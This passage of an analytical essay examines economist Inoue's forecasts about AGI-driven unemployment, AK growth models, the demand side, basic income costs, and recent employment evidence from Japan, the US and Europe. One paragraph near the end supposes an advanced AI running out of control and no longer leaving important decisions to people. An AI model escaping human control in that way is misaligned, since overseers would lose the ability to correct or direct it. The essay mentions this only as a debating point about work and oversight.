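History gives them some support. An earlier version of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out that if automation worked as in a simple Cobb-Douglas model, both growth and capital's share of income should have risen as machines took over more tasks. Instead, both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's recent journal article, makes the same point using the example of computers. The computing power of an ordinary desktop computer has increased about 100 million times since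 the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

Inoue would presumably answer, as he does about unemployment, that AGI differs from earlier machines because it is general. A faster computer could not take over the tasks that held production back, but AGI might. This is a good reply to the historical evidence, because past growth shows that tasks complement one another but provides very little evidence about which tasks a general system will be unable to do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert, but AGI is supposed to handle that kind of decision too.

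The reply is harder to combine with Inoue's own view that some creative work, management and hospitality will remain human. If people only do research, their work can be part of A, and Y = AK still holds. But managers and nurses are part of production. At the 2016 event Inoue suggested that robots could compete even in this kind of work, and that some bartenders would lose to them while others kept winning. Growth can explode only if machines can do all the essential work or customers are willing to do without the human version, so it isn't enough for some bartenders to lose.

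Natural resources would pose a similar problem even if AI replaced every worker. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or raw materials. Inoue explained the stagnation of farming economies by people's inability to make land, yet his AK economy has no land. If production needs some fixed resource that machines can't replace or use more efficiently, that resource will limit growth as land did in farming economies.

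Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are much less certain than their basic argument. In their model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and futures with full and incomplete automation look almost identical for the next 75 years. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer sector, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and full automation leads to infinite income around 2060. They estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Halving those estimates nearly eliminates the measured advantage of machines over people in the private business sector.

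The first scenario looks too cautious for a world with AGI as Inoue defines it, because it treats AI as another in a long series of machines. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor criticises even the faster scenario. He or she expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, because automation could come earlier than they allow. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. Inoue is closer to the AI researchers on that question than to most growth economists.

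### The missing demand side

In the growth formula, firms invest everything people save and customers buy everything else, so demand cannot be weak. But Inoue had warned of a demand slump in his 2016 book. In his 2018 talk, he recommended creating more money and redistributing income on a large scale to prevent one. He argued that even the rich should want this, because their businesses would shrink if other people could not afford to buy anything.

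He also thought a successful policy might not bring back jobs. According to Hitachi's report of the 2016 event, firms might meet the extra demand with AI and robots instead of hiring people. In his early models, by contrast, enough money growth restored full employment.

Inoue did not put these warnings into the growth formula. His early models allow a rough calculation, though the result is an inference that he has not stated himself. In those models with a constant rate of technological change, money has to grow as fast as potential output to keep prices stable. In the worked example, money growth would have to rise from 3.5 percent a year to 8.4 percent over fifty years. A central bank that stayed at 3.5 percent would end up with deflation of 4.9 percent a year. With the textbook sticky-price numbers used earlier (β of 0.96 and κ of 0.1), output would then be about 2 percent below potential,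 which is a real loss but hardly a severe slump in an economy that has become more than seventeen times as large.

The bigger shortfalls in the 2008 model are a poor guide here because they depend on unemployment and falling wages, and this economy would have hardly any workers. The AK example would also take nearly 200 years to reach the 50 percent growth at which that model breaks down.

A severe slump would more likely come from the distribution of income, which none of these formulas include. Owners of capital are usually richer than workers and save more of what they earn. In the AK formula, raising the saving rate s from 0.25 to 0.35 raises initial growth from 3.5 to 6.5 percent. In Inoue's argument for redistribution, however, the same saving means fewer customers and less reason to build machines. Which effect is stronger depends on whether firms keep investing when most people have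 no wages to spend, as the AK formula assumes they do.

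## Public forecasts, basic income and the evidence so far

Inoue made his best-known forecast before he had published a book on AI. In October 2015 the business weekly *Shukan Economist* ran his article on the occupations AI would take, under the headline that only a tenth of the population would be able to work in 30 years. About half of Japan's population had a job then, so the forecast implies about four in five jobs would be gone by 2045. Some readers remember it as nine in ten, including 陳, who writes in *【一流讀書人導讀】《2030年僱用大崩壞》*, a Taiwanese guide to the Chinese edition of Inoue's 2016 book, that 90 percent of people will lose their work. This overstates the forecast, because children and most pensioners have no job to lose.

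An editor may have written the headline, but the number became associated with Inoue. The profile from MLIT, the transport ministry, includes a later interview whose title also refers to only a tenth of the population working. The profile lists the 2016 book with the subtitle "The great employment collapse of 2030". By then he had appeared on NHK's political debate programme *Nichiyo Toron* and on several commercial news and variety shows. He had also given the first briefing in a Japan National Press Club series on basic income, which he argued was indispensable in the age of AI.

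Ministries also invited Inoue to speak. In September 2018 he spoke to a transport ministry study group on 2050. On 15 April 2026 he presented slides on work in 2050 online, at the second session of a communications ministry study group on the relationship between people and digital technology. The minutes of that session still list him as an associate professor.

Between the two talks, in July 2024, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) published a report on how AI is changing the labour market. The report's references include *AI Unemployment*, so officials at least consulted the book, but the official summary seems to contain little of Inoue's argument. 加藤, in *世界経済の潮流2024年Ⅰについて*, describes a chapter about which jobs AI will assist or replace and how governments can retrain workers.

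### Ten years of dates

| When | Where | Date for AGI | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | *Shukan Economist* | | A tenth of the population working in 30 years |
| August 2016 | Talk with Takahashi | About 2030 | |
| June 2018 | Talk to AI researchers | About 2030 | Copying a whole brain in software: about 2120 |
| September 2018 | Transport ministry | Perhaps from about 2025 | AI visible in economic statistics about 2030, or 2025 at the earliest |
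| April 2021 | Keio magazine | | Manual work starts to decline about 2030 |
| 2025 | Advertising journal | 2027 possible | General-purpose robots in the 2030s |
| April 2026 | Communications ministry | About 2030 | General-purpose robots in the 2030s; very few people working in 2050 |

Inoue took the 2030 date from others. Biz/Zine (2016), which hosted the talk with Takahashi, presented it as what people were saying at the time. He has kept to it for ten years, apart from two dates before 2030, also taken from others. In September 2018 he mentioned a prediction that AI would understand the meaning of words by about 2025, and said AGI might follow, but warned that many AI researchers doubted AGI was possible at all. In 2025 he cited two widely read forecasts by former OpenAI researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which both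 put AGI in 2027. Inoue thought that date could no longer be ruled out, though he also sketched a path on which AGI arrives by 2030.

So the return to 2030 in his 2026 slides may be a smaller retreat than it looks. But he had meanwhile loosened his definition from the average specialist's level to the average worker's. Because the later date is for an easier test, the delay is longer than the three years between 2027 and 2030. He put a question mark after both dates and gave no probabilities.

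His forecasts about particular abilities are easier to check. In 2018 he expected people to keep doing work that needs thought and understanding, because AI had trouble with abstract concepts. By 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT could answer a broad range of economics questions more accurately than the average economist. In 2018 he also listed creative work as safe. His 2026 timeline places a "crisis of creators", which began with generative AI in 2023, before the crises for office workers, scientists and manual workers. He was roughly right about when machines would handle language, but wrong about which workers would be affected first.

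### Office work first, then manual work

Inoue sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether people handle symbols (in "information space") or things (in "real space"). Machines took over much of the routine work in factories, and then computers did the same in offices. In 2018 he expected AI to take over work next from accountants, lawyers and bank loan officers. He thought finance was especially exposed because it deals mostly in numbers and involves almost no physical work. He expected care work and construction to be automated last, since they require capable robots as well as capable AI.

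Robot bodies are difficult to build. Inoue wrote in 2025 that robots still struggled to grip a tomato or fold a shirt. In the 2026 slides he used the example of hairdressing, where heads differ in shape, the cut must be accurate to a millimetre and can't be undone, customers disagree about what looks good, and a mistake with the scissors could injure someone. Even so, he considers the cost of buying and running robots a bigger obstacle than dexterity.

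In 2021 Inoue expected the technology for almost fully automated logistics to be ready around 2030 and to take about 15 more years to spread. If general-purpose robots arrive in 2035 and spread at the same speed, they will be common around 2050. For only a tenth of the population to be working by 2045, the robots would have to spread faster than he assumed for logistics.

The delay also affects his argument that displaced workers will have nowhere to go because AGI will already be doing the next job. Until the robots come, that is true only of jobs done on a computer, so even on his own timeline the argument applies in full only from the 2030s or later. In the meantime, Inoue wants office workers to move into manual work, and thinks many of them would be happier there. In 2025 Japan had about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerical work and about five per applicant for construction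 work. He proposed better pay and status for manual jobs to encourage the move.

Price-sensitive demand could also save jobs. If productivity in an industry rises by a factor p, prices fall in proportion, and the price elasticity of demand is a constant ε, employment changes by a factor of

p^(ε−1)

If productivity doubles, employment rises by 41 percent when the demand elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when it is 0.5. But the increase in employment depends on each extra sale still requiring some human work. If AGI can do the whole job, a company can serve twice as many customers by running more software, and elastic demand no longer helps its former employees.

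### The case for basic income and its cost

Inoue doesn't think new creative jobs would solve the problem. Incomes in most occupations today are bunched around the middle, but he argues that in creative ones the largest group earns less than 100,000 yen a year and a few stars earn a great deal. An economy could therefore have plenty of work and still leave most people poor. He wrote in 2021 that an unemployed person would probably be angry to be told to "just become a YouTuber".

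His usual proposal, 70,000 yen a month for everyone, would cost

70,000 yen × 12 months × 124 million people ≈ 104 trillion yen a year

That cost was more than Japan's general-account budget when he spoke at the transport ministry in 2018. He rounded it to 100 trillion yen and said that cuts to child allowances, unemployment insurance and other spending would still leave 64 trillion yen to cover. One way to cover it was to raise income tax rates by 25 percentage points.

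The gross cost makes the scheme look more expensive than it would be for most households. With a flat tax increase of 25 points, a single person earning 3.36 million yen would pay 840,000 yen more in tax and receive 840,000 yen in basic income. Anyone earning less would gain, not counting any benefits the government cut. Inoue mentioned a negative income tax as an alternative, in which the state pays or collects only the difference, so a person earning 2 million yen would receive 340,000 yen. He also suggested a higher inheritance tax, and was not worried about deficits because the Bank of Japan was buying up government debt. But he acknowledged that the main question was whether the rich could bear the extra burden and would accept it.

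This plan suits the economy of 2018 better than the one he predicts. A 25-point tax increase that raises 64 trillion yen implies 256 trillion yen of taxable income, most of which is pay. If labour's share of income approached zero, the government would have to tax the owners of capital instead, though it would also have much more to tax. In the worked example of an AK economy, output triples in 25 years, so the same share of output would pay for about 217,000 yen a month at today's prices. Inoue has said that the payment could rise as AI and robots improve. It would need to, since few people could live on 70,000 yen a month alone.

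He answered the worry about laziness with evidence from trials. In a 2018 talk, he said that people hardly worked less, and that those who did were often young people returning to school or parents taking longer leave. One of his examples was Iran, which he wrongly described, both in that talk and in his slides for AI researchers, as paying about 1.8 million yen a year. Iran's scheme began in 2010 at about 45 dollars a month per person, so his figure was probably the payment's equivalent at American incomes. Trials of small or temporary payments also can't show how people would respond to a permanent income. That limitation matters less if he is right about AI, because there is little reason to worry about people turning down work when there are too few jobs.

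In 2021 Inoue wrote that he had expected people to see the need for basic income only around 2030, but that the pandemic had brought this forward by ten years. In 2022 Nippon Ishin no Kai, then an opposition party, backed a basic income payment of 60,000 yen a month. But Inoue was still asking for the policy in April 2026, so the pandemic evidently changed less than he had hoped.

### The work people would keep

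Inoue usually lists three kinds of work that he expects to survive AGI: creativity, management and hospitality, or "CMH". These include the work of novelists, researchers, factory managers, nurses and masseurs. He thinks most remaining office jobs will consist of directing AI or of "ghost work", the inconspicuous human labour that keeps AI systems running, such as labelling violent images.

His reason is that AI lacks a human body and brain. A person with an itchy back feels the discomfort, thinks of making a back-scratcher, and can tell whether the prototype works. An AI has information about the itch only if someone has described it. He also doubts that an AI trained on every painting before Impressionism could have recognised the appeal of the first Impressionist pictures, because nothing in its data would show that people liked them. He thinks this limit will last until someone copies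 an entire brain in software, probably in the next century.

He concedes in the 2026 slides that an AI with enough data can imitate human will, experience and value judgements, so his argument applies only to tastes that nobody has yet expressed. A company can discover those by paying a few hundred people to try its products, and a single person with an itch can supply the idea for a back-scratcher that is made in the millions. Inoue gives a good reason to expect some human work to remain, but his argument doesn't show that there will be much. He seems to agree, since he predicts that only a small minority will work in 2050 while most people organise their lives around hobbies, housework, children or play.

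The ghost work estimate he quotes in the same slides fits less well with that picture. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri estimate that 60 percent of today's jobs worldwide could become some form of ghost work by 2055. In Japan, where about half the population works, that would be about 30 percent of the population, three times his own figure. The two figures are compatible only if most of this work is so occasional that he wouldn't count it as employment.

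The forecast that a tenth of the population will be working conflicts more seriously with *The Second Great Divergence*, in which Inoue assumed perfect substitution and the employment rate approached 0 percent. Under that assumption, there is no CMH work that only people can do. If he drops the assumption and the remaining work is essential, pay for it should rise as everything else gets cheaper, and labour's share need not approach zero. The forecast is easiest to defend as a stage on the way to the model's long-run outcome, but Inoue describes the CMH jobs as lasting.

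In 2026 Inoue added an argument from safety. He sees a contradiction between the claim that a highly advanced AI might run out of control and destroy humanity and the claim that it will do all human work. As long as AI might run out of control, he argues, people must keep making the important decisions, which is itself work.

This is sound advice but a weak forecast. A company with faster rivals may hand decisions to AI even though that is dangerous, and an AI that had escaped control would not leave the important decisions to people. Both claims could then come true. Even a careful society might need only a few people to make the final decisions.

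Those people would also need to understand what they were approving. At the April meeting a committee member, Oyama, asked how people who had never made anything could direct an AI rather than being led by it. Inoue replied that skills would lose their value in the labour market but that people would still need them to direct AI well, so schools should teach people to direct AI and workers should get hands-on experience. He didn't explain who would pay for that experience once companies had no use for beginners, a problem at least as serious for safety as for making apps.

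### Economists who expect less disruption

Kotaro Tsuru, an economist at Keio, has tried to correct what he calls excessive pessimism about AI. In *The Economics of AI*, Tsuru (2021) traced this pessimism to the mid-2010s, when many people vaguely imagined AI as a robot with nearly human intelligence. Inoue wrote his first article and book on the subject in that period, though Tsuru doesn't name him. Tsuru accepts that AI differs from earlier technology because it can take over tacit knowledge. But he emphasises how AI can complement people, whereas Inoue asks what will happen once something close to that imagined robot exists.

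Other critics have focused on a number Inoue used in 2015, the 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Koichi Iwamoto, of the government-backed research institute RIETI, complained that the Japanese media kept repeating this number and ignored later research. He wrote in *人工知能（AI）等と「雇用の未来」「人材育成・働き方」* that hardly anyone now took it seriously and that experts agreed that the share was about a tenth.

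The labour economist Hiroaki Miyamoto explained that Frey and Osborne's main mistake was to rate whole occupations, although each job consists of many tasks and a machine may be able to do only some of them. Miyamoto (2026) reported in *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか* ("Will people lose their jobs as AI advances?") that a later study of the tasks workers actually do lowered the estimated share of American jobs at high risk from 38 to 9 percent. Inoue has largely accepted this criticism. He now breaks a shop assistant's job into tasks such as running the till and checking deliveries, and asks how many assistants a shop will need. The lower estimates concern technology that existed or was in sight when the researchers made them, so they are not forecasts of what AGI would do.

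Miyamoto found little clear evidence that past technological progress permanently raised unemployment, and in many studies faster growth goes with lower unemployment. But he does not dismiss Inoue's scenario. He wrote that if AI approaches AGI, wages might first rise and then fall abruptly as machines take over more tasks. His research with Noritaka Kudoh suggests that job losses can spread suddenly once it becomes easy enough to replace people with machines, and that the damage is greater where workers have trouble changing jobs, as they do in Japan. Miyamoto and Inoue therefore disagree more about how confidently anyone can predict the effects of AGI than about what those effects would be.

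At the April meeting, a committee member named Shineha questioned whether a society with such large inequalities could be called rich. Inoue answered that a few "super workers" would earn most of the money and many people would find almost no work, so the country needed something like basic income. In its later summary of the talk, the ministry kept his description of a society with few jobs but great wealth, and added that whether people would also be rich in spirit was open to discussion.

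### What has happened to employment

Daiji Kawaguchi, also of RIETI, reviewed the evidence in *AI and Employment* in October 2025 and wrote that technology had not caused massive job losses since Frey and Osborne's forecast. In Denmark, researchers linked a survey on generative AI use to administrative records and compared users with non-users in 2023 and 2024. They found no effect on income or working hours. This is useful evidence about early chatbots, but comparing employed people is not well suited to finding jobs that companies never advertised.

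A study of American industries and states by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis bears more directly on Inoue's reasoning. Inoue argues that it makes little difference whether a technology replaces people or helps them, since a tool that speeds up everyone's PowerPoint slides will replace the person whose job was to make them. Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages fell where AI could do more of the work without human help, and rose where it needed people to work with it. Inoue could reply that gains in one industry may hide losses in another, as when an online shop hires engineers and high-street shops close. Still, the result counts against treating the two kinds of technology as equivalent.

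Studies from 2026 give some support to his concern about office work, but mainly for young people, and the evidence is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to the news site Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring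 of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains part of the decline.

A fall in hiring with little change in total employment could mean that companies are using AI to avoid hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. It could also reflect an ordinary slowdown, when firms often stop recruiting first. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI helps to separate the two explanations, but exposed jobs may differ in other ways, such as how much companies over-hired during the pandemic.

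The clearest figure for Japan is a projection by the economy ministry, reported in the Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (2026). The ministry expects a surplus of 4.37 million clerical workers in 2040, along with shortages of 1.24 million science graduates and 910,000 people from technical high schools. *Akahata* objects that the ministry assumed high growth and only compared what AI can do with what jobs require. The projection resembles the mismatch Inoue describes between office and manual work, but on a far smaller scale. The surplus is about 6 percent of Japan's workforce, whereas his 2015 forecast implies the loss of about 80 percent of jobs by 2045. Japan's ageing population makes AI's effect harder to detect, since companies can reduce office staff by not replacing people who retire.

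These findings are consistent with Inoue's timing. In 2018 he expected AI's effects to appear in the statistics around 2030, and in 2025 at the earliest, so a gap among young workers by 2026 is near the early end of his range. But the studies cover AI that still leaves people many other jobs to move to, and his forecast for 2045 or 2050 depends on those jobs becoming scarce. A better test will come if AI meets his definition of AGI and the office workers it displaces look for new work on a computer. If most of them find it at similar pay, his main argument about unemployment will be wrong, even if many of the old jobs are gone.
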